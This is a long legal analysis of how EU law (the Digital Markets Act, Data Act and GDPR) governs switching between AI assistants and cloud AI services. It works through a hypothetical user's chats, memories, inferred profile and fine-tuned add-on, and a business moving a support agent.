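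Chatbots that offer online search qualify for Google's search data, because Article 6(11) covers providers of search engines. Consistent with this, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act six weeks later. A recipient must have at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU, and must either have offered search there for at least two years or be a newer company with more than €50 million in investment. It may use the data only to improve its search service, not to train a general-purpose AI model, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. The price covers Google's additional costs and a reasonable return, with a possible extra margin in exceptional cases, such as when the recipient runs a very large search engine.

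### Google's court challenge

Google must start sharing search data in January 2027 unless a court intervenes. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reports that the company challenged both July decisions on 29 September 2026. Google argues that Android is already open to other services and that the search measures lack safeguards, according to *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (Euronews, 2026).

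Google also asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, for interim measures to suspend its obligations while the case continues. In its statement in The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), Google based this request on the risk to users' privacy under Article 6(11), which covers search data, so the Android timetable may not be affected. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request yet. A challenge doesn't suspend a Commission decision by itself, so the search data and Android deadlines both still apply.

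### What a user who switches gains

The Android measures should make it easier to try a rival assistant, because users don't have to move live context such as their calendar. A new assistant can read next week's appointments on the first day, from the same source as Gemini. The measures also support multi-homing, or using more than one assistant. From 2028, a user could call one assistant by name for work and another for cooking.

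Search data help less directly, by letting a rival give better answers to everyone. The shared data contain no individual search histories, so users who want their own history in a new assistant must request it under the DMA's portability duty.

Neither decision covers the old assistant's memory. After a switch, the new assistant could look up that the client's meeting is now on Thursday, but it wouldn't have the user's instruction to Gemini months ago never to book anything before ten, or their discussion of how to handle this client. Central access to app data comes closest, but it includes only what an app stores on the phone and its developer agrees to share. The maker of an assistant could leave its memories out, and has a commercial reason to do so. The decisions also give someone moving from ChatGPT to Claude no access to old conversations, because they bind only Google.

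The measures could even create new lock-in. A rival with access to the user's screen, messages and appointments may build a detailed memory much faster than one limited to what the user types. A person who leaves Gemini for such a rival might find it just as hard to leave the rival a year later. As Bologa notes, opening a market doesn't necessarily limit what companies learn about their users.

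## Switching duties for cloud and business AI services

A company that runs its customer service on a hosted AI agent can't use the GDPR's right to data portability to change provider, because that right belongs to the individuals the data concern. The DMA helps only customers of designated services. The EU's *Data Act* (2023) covers many of the remaining cases by setting a procedure for leaving a "data processing service", its term for a cloud or online software service. The procedure applies to providers of every size, including foreign ones with customers in the EU. Most of it has applied since September 2025, and a complete ban on switching charges takes effect on 12 January 2027.

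### From notice to erasure

The provider must describe the customer's switching rights in a written contract that the customer can read and save before signing. The contract must list every category of data the customer can take away, and the provider must keep an online register of the formats it supplies that data in. Before starting to use a service, a careful buyer can therefore find out how hard it will be to leave.

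| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The customer announces that it will switch, move to its own computers or have its data erased | At most two months |
| Transition | The provider exports the data and helps with the move while the service continues | At most 30 days, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible |
| Retrieval | The customer can still fetch anything it missed | At least 30 days |
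| Erasure | The provider deletes the customer's data and digital assets | After the retrieval period, if the switch succeeded |

A provider that uses the full notice and transition periods can take about three months to complete a move. If it needs more than 30 days for the transition, it must tell the customer within 14 working days of the request and prove that 30 days is unfeasible. The customer can extend the transition once without such proof, for as long as it thinks appropriate. The old service keeps running under the existing contract during the transition, so the customer can test the new service before giving up the old one. The contract ends when the switch succeeds. If the customer only wants its data erased, there is no transition, and the contract ends when the notice period does.

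The old provider extracts the data in a machine-readable format, and the customer and the new provider load them into the new service. Nearly all the duties fall on the old provider. The new provider must cooperate in good faith, but the switching chapter does not require it to accept everything the customer brings.

### Charges and penalties

Moving a large archive out of a cloud can be expensive because providers charge for outgoing data (egress charges). Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a departing customer no more than the direct cost of the switch. From that date, it may not charge for egress or for the help the law requires.

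A customer that switches still pays the normal service fees until the contract ends, and the provider can charge for extra help if the customer asks for it and agrees to the price in advance. A customer that uses two services in parallel may also have to pay egress charges, limited to the provider's costs. The Data Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that a switch moves data once, whereas parallel use can move it continually. That is a fair point about costs, but it means the law supports parallel use less than switching.

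Early termination penalties are a larger gap, because the definition of switching charges excludes them. A provider can impose them if it gave the customer clear information about them before the contract began. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act doesn't make clear which penalties are permissible.

Suppose a company signs a three-year contract at a discount and leaves after one year. A penalty that recovers the discount looks "proportionate", as the preamble puts it. A penalty equal to the remaining two years' fees would make leaving cost as much as staying, and the company could argue that this is a commercial obstacle to switching, which Article 23 forbids. The provider could reply that the law expressly allows penalties for leaving early. The company has the better argument against a very high penalty, because the ban on obstacles would achieve little if providers could charge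 any amount, but the Act gives no figure for settling disputes over penalties between these two levels.

### Exportable data and digital assets

A switching customer can take two kinds of material, one of which is exportable data. These are the input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service has directly or indirectly generated or helped to generate. This category is broader in some respects than "provided" data under the GDPR, since it covers non-personal data and expressly includes output. A business customer therefore doesn't need to argue that it "provided" a model's replies.

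Digital assets are things in digital form, such as applications, that the customer has a right to use independently of the contract it is leaving. The preamble also mentions settings, access permissions and containers (packages of software that can run on different computers). A program the customer wrote or licensed elsewhere qualifies, but a tool that came with the subscription doesn't, because the right to use it ends with the subscription.

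The provider can withhold its own or a third party's material if intellectual property rights or trade secrets protect it. According to the preamble, it can also withhold data about the service's security if releasing it would make the service vulnerable to attack. The contract must list the categories of internal data that the provider excludes because they could reveal its trade secrets, and these exclusions must not "impede or delay the switching process".

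That condition probably means that a provider can't use its trade secrets as a reason to delay the rest of the export or to supply it in a form that nobody else can interpret. The condition could be read more broadly, so that any inconvenience cancels the exclusion, since almost anything a provider withholds makes switching a little harder. But then it would make no sense for another provision to say that providers need not hand over digital assets that are trade secrets.

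### Infrastructure and software

The technical duties depend on what the customer rents. Infrastructure services supply servers, storage and networks, on which customers run their own software. Their providers must take all reasonable measures in their power to help the customer reach "functional equivalence" at the new provider. This means a minimum level of functionality, where the features both services share give materially comparable results for the same input. The old provider must supply information, technical support and, where appropriate, tools, but doesn't have to rebuild the customer's system in a competitor's cloud.

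Providers of platforms, on which customers build applications, and of finished software don't have to give this help, but they must offer open interfaces, free of charge, to customers and to the providers those customers are moving to. The interfaces must come with enough information for a developer to write software that communicates with the service. If the EU has published interoperability standards for that type of service, the provider must make its service compatible with them after a transition of at least 12 months. If there are no such standards, the provider must export the data, on request, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format.

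For AI services, the Data Act provides the most help where switching is technically easiest. A company that rents servers with AI chips and runs an openly available model on them is an infrastructure customer. It can install the same model elsewhere and expect similar answers, and it is entitled to help with the move. A company that uses the provider's own model has no right to equivalent results, although it has more to lose, because its new model may answer the same question differently. There is a practical reason not to grant that right, since the old provider couldn't recreate its model at a competitor without giving it away.

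### Custom-built services and test versions

Providers of custom-built services have fewer duties. The exemption applies if the provider built most of a service's main features for one customer, or developed all its components for that customer, and doesn't offer the service at broad commercial scale through the provider's catalogue. A consultancy that develops a claims-handling agent for a single insurer could qualify. The exemption shouldn't apply if an insurer writes its own instructions for a standard agent platform, because the provider still sells that platform widely.

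A custom-built service must still follow the notice, export and erasure rules. It is exempt only from the duties to help with functional equivalence and match interoperability standards, and from the limits on switching charges. The provider must tell the customer about these exemptions before they sign, and the full duties apply if it later sells the service widely.

Test versions are exempt from the whole switching chapter if the provider offers them for evaluation, outside normal production use, and for a limited time. AI companies often release new features as a "preview" or "beta", sometimes for many months, and customers come to depend on them. Labeling a feature a preview shouldn't be enough to exempt it, but a company that builds its customer service on one takes some risk that the switching rules won't apply, in addition to the technical risk.

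### Which AI services are "data processing services"

The Data Act defines a data processing service as a digital service that gives customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources. The resources must be configurable, scale with demand, and be available quickly with little effort from the provider. In a "shared pool", many customers use the same equipment but the service processes each customer's work separately. No court seems to have applied this definition to an AI service yet.

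A hosted assistant, such as a business subscription to ChatGPT or Claude, fits most of the Data Act's definition of a data processing service. It runs on the provider's computers, which many companies share, and a customer can add users within minutes. The Act's preamble also names software as a service, meaning finished programs that customers use online, as one of the three main types of data processing service.

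The better test for a data processing service is whether it processes material that customers give it. Under this test a business assistant is covered, because it processes customers' documents and questions, much as an online accounting program processes invoices. A newspaper's website is not, because it delivers the newspaper's own content. A provider could object that its subscribers get answers and never touch any computing resources. This objection has some force against a broad reading under which indirectly renting time on shared servers is enough, since that reading would cover the newspaper's website too. But requiring direct access to computing resources would exclude most business software, which is clearly meant to be covered, judging by the preamble.

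The same argument could apply to private subscriptions, because the Act's definition of a customer includes individuals. Its ban on obstacles to moving data also mentions customers who have used a free tier. A provider might object that a private user configures almost nothing, but a few settings and a project folder may be enough to defeat that objection.

Developers usually reach a model through an API. Their software sends text to the model and receives a reply, and they pay by volume. API access fits the idea of elastic computing resources better than a chat window does, because a developer can send ten requests one day and a million the next. However, the developer has little control over the underlying machines and mainly buys the model's output.

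The classification makes little difference for a basic API. The developer's own software keeps the conversation and sends the relevant parts with every request, so the provider may have little to export. Most of the work of switching is rewriting code and prompts for another model. The classification matters more when the API also stores files, conversations or fine-tuned models. The duty to offer open interfaces doesn't by itself require two companies' APIs to accept the same commands.

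The switching duties most clearly apply to agent platforms, on which companies build agents that use their documents and software. The customer chooses a model, connects tools, sets permissions and pays for the capacity it uses, which closely matches what the preamble calls platform as a service. A dispute is more likely over whether the new service qualifies as a destination. The right to switch covers services of the same type, meaning those with the same primary objective, main functionalities and service model. A move from one agent platform to another should meet this test, but a provider could argue that a bare model API is a different type of service. The customer could avoid the problem by moving the agent to its own computers, because the Act covers such moves separately.

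Many agent platforms run on a larger company's cloud. These platforms have switching duties towards their customers and, as cloud customers, also have the right to switch clouds.

### Moving a support agent

A furniture retailer has used a standard agent platform for two years to answer questions about deliveries and returns. The agent works from written instructions, an index of the retailer's manuals and policies, and a model that the platform fine-tuned on old support emails. The platform has kept logs of every conversation. If the retailer gives two months' notice on 15 January 2027, the transition starts on 15 March and ends by 14 April, and the retrieval period lasts until at least 14 May. If the platform can justify the maximum transition of seven months, the transition ends by 15 October and the retrieval period lasts until at least 14 November. The platform can't charge for the switch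 in either case.

The instructions are the easiest part because the retailer wrote them, which makes them input data. Its settings for tools and permissions should count as digital assets. The platform may also add its own hidden instructions to every conversation, for instance to make the model refuse dangerous requests. Those belong to the platform, which would probably claim them as a trade secret.

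The logs contain customers' questions, which are input data, and the agent's answers, which are output data. Timestamps and records of which manual the agent consulted are metadata from the retailer's use and should also be exportable. The model's intermediate reasoning is harder to classify. The retailer's use generated it, but some AI companies hide it because competitors could train their own models on it. The retailer could request it as output data, and the platform could refuse to export it as a trade secret. The platform would have a reasonable case, because the retailer could still move its agent with a log that shows only the final answers.

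The logs also contain names, addresses and complaints. The Data Act doesn't override the GDPR, so the retailer still needs a legal basis for using this personal data and a suitable contract with the new provider. The switch might be a good time for the retailer to delete conversations it no longer needs.

The manuals behind the document index are input data. The embeddings that make the index searchable were generated indirectly by the retailer's use of the old platform, so the retailer can argue that it is entitled to them too. It would gain little from them, because the new platform can compute its own index from the manuals. Information about how the old platform divided the manuals into passages and labelled them would save more work.

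The fine-tuned model is the most difficult item. The retailer can take its training examples but not the original model's weights, so a dispute would probably concern the adapter, the small add-on in which fine-tuning often stores its results. The retailer could argue that the adapter is exportable data because the retailer's emails helped generate it. The platform could reply that its own training methods produced the adapter, and that the adapter might reveal details of the model. Even if the retailer won, the adapter would be useless without the original model.

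If the platform instead fine-tuned an openly available model, the retailer could obtain that model under its public licence and run it with the adapter elsewhere, so the adapter would have real value. The platform would also have a weaker claim to secrecy, since the model's design is already public. The provider must list everything the retailer can take, so the contract should say which of these items are included. If the contract excludes the adapter, the retailer can use the same examples to fine-tune another model at its own expense.

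During the transition, the retailer can put a few hundred old questions to both agents and compare the answers, while paying both providers' ordinary fees. The law removes the fee for leaving, but the retailer's staff still have to rewrite instructions, reconnect the order system and check that the new agent doesn't promise refunds the company doesn't offer.

### The Digital Omnibus and older contracts

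The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would relax the switching duties for some contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. One exemption would cover services that the provider has largely adapted to a customer's needs, a looser test than the current one for custom-built services. Another would cover services from small and medium-sized companies and from slightly larger "small mid-caps". Infrastructure services would get neither exemption, and switching charges would still have to end. The proposal would also confirm that these smaller providers can include proportionate early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts.

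The Commission's reason is that renegotiating old contracts is expensive, particularly for small providers. Their customers would lose switching rights they already have. The effect on AI services should shrink over time, because the new contracts companies are signing for agents and assistants would remain under the full rules.

With the Parliament's committees not voting until February 2027, the proposal can't change the duties before the ban on switching charges takes effect.

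### Data from connected products

Other chapters of the Data Act concern connected products, such as cars, thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners. Users can obtain the data these products generate and have it sent to another company. The rules cover virtual assistants only where they interact with a connected product. Data from a request to lower the heating is therefore covered, but data from a request for a recipe isn't, even if both are made to the same speaker. The Data Act also excludes information that a company infers from product data through additional investment, such as a prediction of when the household will be at home.

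Companies designated as gatekeepers can't receive product data under this right, and they can't encourage users to obtain the data and pass it on. A user could have a thermostat's history sent to OpenAI or Anthropic for use in an assistant, but not to Google, Amazon or Apple. Gatekeepers can still obtain such data in other lawful ways, such as through an agreement with the manufacturer. The ban applies to the whole company, so if the Commission designated OpenAI for ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to let users export more data under the DMA and could no longer receive product data under the Data Act.

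### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the DMA

On 18 November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure under the DMA, although neither meets the usual thresholds. Its *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) also announced a third investigation, into whether the DMA's rules suit cloud computing.

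In June 2026 the Commission provisionally concluded that it should designate both AWS and Azure. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) describes them as the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU and as an important gateway between businesses and their customers. A summary by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, adds that the Commission pointed to lock-in and high switching costs. According to the summary, the Commission also considered the two companies' AI tools a deciding factor when businesses choose a cloud, and found that much of the new demand for AI stays within their ecosystems.

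ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* argues that the Commission confuses size with being a gateway. The distinction is real. An app store controls which apps its users can find, whereas shoppers don't find an online store through AWS and probably don't know that Amazon hosts it. But the DMA lists cloud computing as a core platform service, as ICLE accepts, so lawmakers must have expected some clouds to qualify as gateways. A store that can't easily move its systems also depends on its cloud to reach customers, even if they never notice.

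The Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the DMA on 8 December 2026, about three weeks after its 12-month target. This is the first time it has extended the DMA to cloud services, and the companies have six months to comply, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla*. Their duties therefore begin in June 2027. El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026) reports that Amazon will appeal and that Microsoft has criticised the Commission for leaving out Google's cloud.

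The Data Act guarantees a one-time move, and designation under the DMA adds continuous access to data. If the furniture retailer ran its agent on Azure, it could use the DMA's data right for business users to keep a second agent up to date at another provider. The Data Act would let a cloud provider charge what such a transfer costs it, but the DMA requires free access to the data it covers. The DMA also forbids disproportionate conditions for ending a service, which would give customers of both clouds another argument against high termination penalties.

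How much this helps with AI depends on what the designations include. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to many companies' models through Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, and they could argue that these two services are separate from the cloud services the Commission designated. The Commission could answer that customers buy, run and pay for them as part of AWS and Azure, and that AI tools were part of its preliminary reasoning. The designations don't cover the platforms that OpenAI and Anthropic run themselves, even where those companies rent computing power from Amazon or Microsoft.

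## Which parts of an assistant's stored context each duty covers

In this hypothetical example, Marta has paid for an AI assistant for two years and now prefers a competitor's. She lives in Belgium and uses the assistant mostly for private matters, but has one project for the piano lessons she gives at weekends. Her account contains 1,400 chats, 100 saved memories, a profile inferred from her behaviour, 60 project files, half a page of custom instructions, connections to her email and calendar, and a search index of her chats. The provider has also fine-tuned a small add-on to its model on her chats, which is unusual for a private customer.

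No court or regulator seems to have gone through such an account and decided what the user may take, so most answers come from applying general rules. Data is classed here as settled if the text of a law or uncontested guidance clearly lets Marta take it, excluded if the text or the regulators' guidance leaves it out, and arguable if there are serious arguments on both sides.

Three of the laws each set a condition that must be met before the law covers any part of a user's account. Consumer law gives nothing to a user who is leaving for a better product and has no legal ground, such as a defect, to terminate the contract. The Data Act helps her only if a private subscription counts as a data processing service, which is arguable. Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act would help her only if the Commission designated the assistant.

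Almost everything in the account is Marta's personal data, because it is information about an identified person. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 ChatGPT memories from people who had obtained their data through the GDPR's right of access. A language model applying the GDPR's definition classified only 28% of the memories as containing personal data. The true legal share should be much higher, because even a memory like "User likes Nirvana", which was in the study and names nobody, describes an identifiable person when it is stored in that person's account. The right of access (Article 15) therefore covers nearly every layer. Most disputes are about the rights designed for moving data.

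### What Marta typed, uploaded and connected

Marta's messages and custom instructions are clearly provided data. Article 20 of the GDPR covers them, the DMA would too, and they are input data under the Data Act. The same is true of the few memories she dictated, such as "remember that I teach on Saturdays", even if the software tidied up her wording.

Article 20 covers only data that concern her, so it covers the lease in her files but not a published piano score. She could claim the score as input data under the Data Act, or under consumer law if she had grounds to terminate the contract. A provider would find it easier to export all 60 files than to sort them.

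Marta has to grant a new assistant its own permission to use her email and calendar. *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* (Bendinelli, 2025) points out that most assistants connect to other services through the same open protocol. The new assistant could therefore copy her settings, such as one that lets it read emails but not send them. She chose those settings, so Article 20 should cover them.

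It is less certain whether an export must include the emails that the old assistant has already fetched. Marta arguably provided them by granting access, and the Article 29 Working Party wanted exports to include what people provide "through technical means provided by the controller". A company could object that the text came from her email service, not from her. This matters little in practice, since she can get the same emails from her own inbox.

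The regulators' guidance on both Article 20 and the DMA leaves out derived data, including the search index, but a new provider can rebuild the index from her chats.

### The assistant's replies

A message such as "make the second one shorter" makes no sense without the assistant's replies, but Marta's right to those replies is less certain than most users would expect.

Some of the assistant's replies to Marta may not be her personal data. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice treated an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers as the candidate's data, and an assistant's comments on Marta's job application look similar. But in *YS and Others* (2014), the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data. A provider could argue the same about a general explanation of how leases work. Marta could answer that the explanation, saved with her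 question, shows what she wanted to know and what advice she received.

The March 2021 draft of the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants* covers a related case, assistants that people control by voice. It counts both users' commands and the assistant's answers among the personal data such assistants have access to. Its example of an answer is an appointment from the user's calendar, which is obviously about the user, so the draft gives less help in deciding whether a general explanation is also personal data.

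Article 20 also requires that Marta "provided" the replies. Although the provider's model composed them, the better reading is that they qualify, since exporting only half a conversation would defeat much of the purpose of the right. The Working Party excluded data that a service creates from what the user supplies, which, read literally, could exclude the replies. But the same guidelines require an email service to hand over incoming as well as outgoing messages, even though other people wrote the incoming ones. A chat is also a correspondence, and a complete record of it resembles an activity log more than a credit score. The analogy with email is imperfect because an email service only stores incoming mail, whereas the assistant's provider generates the replies. A court could still decide that users do not "provide" the answers they receive.

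The other two laws are more favourable. The Data Act expressly includes output data, so the replies are covered if the Act applies to Marta's subscription. The EDPB and European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the interplay between the DMA and the GDPR* include data created "at the request of the end user" in portable data. Replies fit that description well, but they also fit the draft's exclusion of data a gatekeeper creates based on what the user provides. The draft equates the excluded data with "derived or inferred data", a label that suits a hidden profile better than an answer the user asked for. Marta would therefore have the better argument, but the final guidelines should mention replies by name.

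### Memories the model wrote from her words

Marta once wrote, "I get migraines whenever I sleep badly." The model saved the memory "Marta has migraines triggered by poor sleep", although she hadn't asked it to. Most memories seem to arise this way. Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of the memories in their study. If Marta is typical, she asked for about four of her 100 memories, and the software added the rest.

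Such a memory is arguably "provided" because everything in it came from Marta. A service that converts speech to text, or corrects the spelling of an address, also changes what the user supplied, but the user still provided it. The Working Party wanted the word interpreted broadly, and the Data Transfer Initiative has warned that a narrow interpretation would reward providers for summarising users' data and deleting the originals. The argument is stronger if Marta has opened the memory and corrected it, because it is then hard to distinguish from a sentence she typed.

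A provider has a good argument for excluding the memory, however. The Working Party excluded derived as well as inferred data, and its examples include data created "by a personalisation or recommendation process", which is the purpose of a memory. The GDPR also defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as health, interests or behaviour, and software that searches 1,400 chats for lasting facts about Marta arguably does this. Each sentence may repeat her words, but the provider's system selected these 100 facts from many thousands. She can already export the chats, so she would still have the information and lose only the selection.

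The GDPR's history doesn't settle whether "provided" data includes observed data. Jourova (2018), then the EU's justice commissioner, recalled in the Commission's letter to the regulators that the negotiators hadn't clearly distinguished the two and had argued mainly about whether companies should transmit data directly to each other. If the negotiators paid little attention to the word "provided", neither side can rely much on their intent.

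In *Beyond Provenance*, Chen, Qin and Lin (2026) model an AI memory as a joint product. The user supplies experiences and corrections, and the company pays for the engineering that keeps the memory useful. In their model, giving either one all the rights weakens the other's incentive to maintain the memory. Greater portability improves access at first but leads to less new memory later, which supports a company's argument for keeping the data it has derived. But they conclude that low portability does more than formal ownership to keep control with the platforms. They checked these theoretical results in a simulated economy, not with real users.

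The most defensible approach is to classify each memory separately. A memory that restates what Marta wrote is provided data in a shorter form, while one that adds a conclusion is inferred data. Dash and colleagues give some idea of the proportions of each. They asked a language model to rate how well each memory followed from the user's conversations.

| Rating | Share of memories | Number of Marta's 100 memories, if hers are typical |
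|---|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% | 77 |
| Logically inferred | 14% | 14 |
| Weakly supported | 5% | 5 |
| Not supported | 4% | 4 |

About three-quarters of her memories would then be portable. The share could be lower, because the model compared each memory with the user's earlier memories as well as the user's messages, so some matches may be to text the software wrote. It could also be higher, because the comparison left out uploaded files, which were the source of some memories the model rated as unsupported.

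The boundary would be difficult to apply. "User likes Nirvana" came from a request for similar bands, and the study's model rated it as only weakly supported. Another user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT saved that he "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet". That memory counted as an inference, though many people would call it a paraphrase. A provider that wanted to exclude inferences would have to sort the memories one by one and defend its choices, so exporting the whole list would be simpler and safer.

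Under the DMA, the dispute would be about whether a memory is "generated through the activity of the end user". Marta could argue that "through" requires only that her activity led to the memory, which would not exist without her chats. She could add that Article 6(9) has no exception for derived data and that its purpose is to make switching easier. Bendinelli assumes that memories would be portable, along with prompts and projects, if the Commission designates an assistant.

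A gatekeeper would reply that its software generated the memory and that Marta's activity was only the input. If any causal link were enough, every advertising profile would be portable too. The draft guidelines also exclude data created "on the basis of the data provided by the end user", which describes a memory almost exactly. Marta can avoid that exclusion for the four memories she requested, but less easily for the other 96.

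The DMA's wording favours the user more than "provided" does, because people generate many things through their activity that they would not say they provided. The draft guidelines are less favourable. If the final version keeps the exclusion unchanged, gatekeepers will have official support for withholding memories that nobody asked them to save. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls for a specific rule making AI memory completely portable, which would end the dispute for every provider, including those the DMA doesn't cover.

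### The profile inferred from her behaviour

Marta's profile contains conclusions she never wrote down, for example that she loses interest in long answers late in the evening and that she is probably planning to leave her job. The software inferred them from when she chatted, which replies she asked it to redo and which subjects she kept returning to.

Under the regulators' guidelines, Article 20 covers the times and the repeated requests because they are observed data, but it doesn't cover the conclusions. *What if you move on from your AI companion* calls this exclusion the GDPR's most important limitation for AI agents, because their value lies in learning what a person prefers. A court could disagree with the guidelines, but the argument that Marta "provided" a guess about her career would be much harder to win than the same argument about her migraines.

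Article 15 of the GDPR gives users a strong right to see the profile an assistant stores about them. A provider that shows them only a summary would have to give them the remaining entries on request, subject to any trade secret protection.

There is more disagreement about whether the DMA covers inferred data. *What if you move on from your AI companion*, written before the draft guidelines, argues that it does because Article 6(9) contains no obvious restriction, but the EDPB and European Commission exclude such data. The Data Act may be Marta's best chance of obtaining the profile in a reusable form, because it covers data generated indirectly by a customer's use, including her profile. But the provider could withhold conclusions that would reveal how its system profiles people.

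Marta could also ask the assistant to describe everything it has concluded about her. Because the description would be a reply made at her request, the argument that it is portable would be stronger than for the profile it came from. But the description might be incomplete, and she could check it only by making an access request.

### Weights tuned on her chats

The add-on that the provider trained on Marta's chats is a file of numbers that adjusts the model's answers to suit her. It is debatable whether this file is personal data. The EDPB said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that its anonymity depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. A file trained on one person's conversations and stored under her account is much more closely linked to her than a general model trained on text from millions of people,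 and its only purpose is to predict what she will want. A provider could object that no number in the file represents a fact about her.

Even if the file is personal data, Article 15 would be an awkward way to get it. The Court of Justice requires a copy to be intelligible, and a person can't understand a list of weights. An authority might instead require the provider to explain what the add-on does and which chats it was trained on, and Marta would learn more from that than from the file.

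Article 20 excludes the add-on as derived data, and the draft guidelines would exclude it from the DMA for the same reason. Under the Data Act, the arguments would be the same as for a business customer's fine-tuned model. In Chen and colleagues' model, a memory must be usable by a different AI model, which rules out anything inseparable from one model's weights. Marta's add-on works only with her old provider's model, which helps explain why the legal answer has little practical effect. She would do better to take the chats and let the new provider train its own add-on.

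If the provider also used her chats to train its general model, she has no realistic claim to any part of that model's weights. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether a user can demand a copy of either kind of weights.

### Other people in her chats

Marta has written at length about her brother's divorce, and her teaching project contains notes on eleven pupils. Her messages about how the divorce affects her concern both her and her brother, so Article 20 covers them. The notes on a pupil's progress are mainly about the pupil, but *Nowak* supports Marta's claim here too, because the Court accepted that an examiner's comments also relate to the examiner. Under the DMA, it would not matter whether the notes concern Marta, since the DMA covers whatever a user provides, including data only about others.

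The Article 29 Working Party's objection to profiling other people with imported data also applies when the new provider already holds data about them. So if Marta's brother uses the same assistant, the provider can't use her imported chats to add the divorce to the memories it stores about him. By the same reasoning, the provider shouldn't train its general model on what she wrote about him, although the 2017 guidelines don't discuss this.

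Marta herself has a duty to her pupils because the stored context includes notes about them. The GDPR doesn't apply to people who handle data for purely personal or household reasons, but paid lessons don't qualify for that exemption. According to the draft from the EDPB and European Commission, users who move other people's data for non-exempt purposes must have a legal basis and inform the people concerned. Marta would probably have to tell the pupils' parents which company now holds the notes, or delete the notes before she switches assistants.

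Both sets of guidelines recommend tools for leaving out other people's data. These are easy to build for a contact list but much harder to build for conversations, where Marta's brother may appear only as "he" in dozens of chats about something else. Letting users select whole chats or projects would be more reliable, and Marta could then move everything except the teaching project.

### A provider that relies on legitimate interests

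Marta pays for conversations, so her contract should cover her chats, and Article 20 should therefore apply to them. It is less clear that the contract covers memory, because an assistant can usually work with its memory switched off. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a contract justifies only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and it doubted that personalised content on a social network met this test.

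That judgment protects people from companies that write extensive data collection into their terms, but it could also make memories less portable. A provider that can't rely on the contract may ask for consent to store memories, which keeps them portable. If it instead claims a legitimate interest in making its product more helpful, every memory would fall outside Article 20, including those that repeat Marta's own words.

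A user could challenge the provider's choice of legal basis. If the provider advertised memory as a main feature of the paid subscription, she could argue that memory is part of what she bought. If she had to switch memory on after reading an explanation, the provider would have trouble denying that it had asked for consent. Both arguments are weaker when memory is on by default.

Marta's health data are better protected. The GDPR requires a special justification for processing them, and legitimate interests do not qualify. The provider would normally need her explicit consent to process a private note about migraines, which would bring the note back within Article 20 if she provided the data herself. Using a language model, Dash and colleagues found sensitive data of this kind in 7% of memories, most often about health. Marta could therefore have a right to export the migraine memory but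 not the one about her Saturday lessons, even though both are in the same list.

The Working Party regarded portability as good practice, but not a duty, where a company relies on legitimate interests. A provider that used this basis to withhold memories from an Article 20 request would still have to show them to Marta under Article 15.

### The answers for each layer

The Article 20 answers assume that the provider relies on consent or a contract.

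| Layer | Origin | GDPR Article 15 | GDPR Article 20 | Consumer law, if she had grounds to terminate | Data Act, if it covers her subscription | DMA Article 6(9), if the assistant were designated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her messages and custom instructions | Provided | Settled | Settled | Excluded as personal data | Settled | Settled |
| Memories she dictated | Provided | Settled | Settled | Excluded as personal data | Settled | Settled |
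| Project files | Provided | Settled for files about her | Settled for files about her | Settled for files without personal data | Settled | Settled |
| Emails and appointments fetched from connected accounts | Arguably provided | Settled | Arguable | Excluded as personal data | Arguable | Arguable |
| The assistant's replies | Generated at her request | Settled for replies about her, otherwise arguable | Arguable | Arguable for replies without personal data | Settled | Arguable |
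| Memories the model wrote from her words | Provided or derived | Settled | Arguable | Excluded as personal data | Arguable | Arguable |
| Profile inferred from behaviour | Inferred | Settled | Excluded by guidelines | Excluded as personal data | Arguable | Excluded by draft guidelines |
| Search index | Derived | Arguable | Excluded by guidelines | Excluded | Arguable | Excluded by draft guidelines |
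| Add-on tuned on her chats | Derived | Arguable | Excluded by guidelines | Excluded | Arguable | Excluded by draft guidelines |

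## The export and import tools that AI companies offer

In December 2025, Bendinelli wrote that most AI chatbots let users export their data but none let them import it. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic and Google were both promoting import tools. These let users start moving their context without waiting for a court to decide what the law covers. Users still have to transfer the data themselves, and some of it is lost in the process.

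### What users can take out

ChatGPT users can request an export in the app's settings or through a web form, which also works for people who can't sign in. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the archive can take up to seven days to arrive, well within the GDPR's one-month limit. If the user requested it in the settings, the download link expires after 24 hours. The archive is a ZIP file with the conversations in JSON and other account data in CSV or other formats. It also contains a viewer that opens in a web browser, so people can search their old chats without technical knowledge.

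OpenAI's export can't restore chats that the user has deleted. The company promises "chat history and other relevant account data" but doesn't say whether this includes saved memories or the inferred profile of the user. If they are missing, users can request them under the GDPR's right of access.

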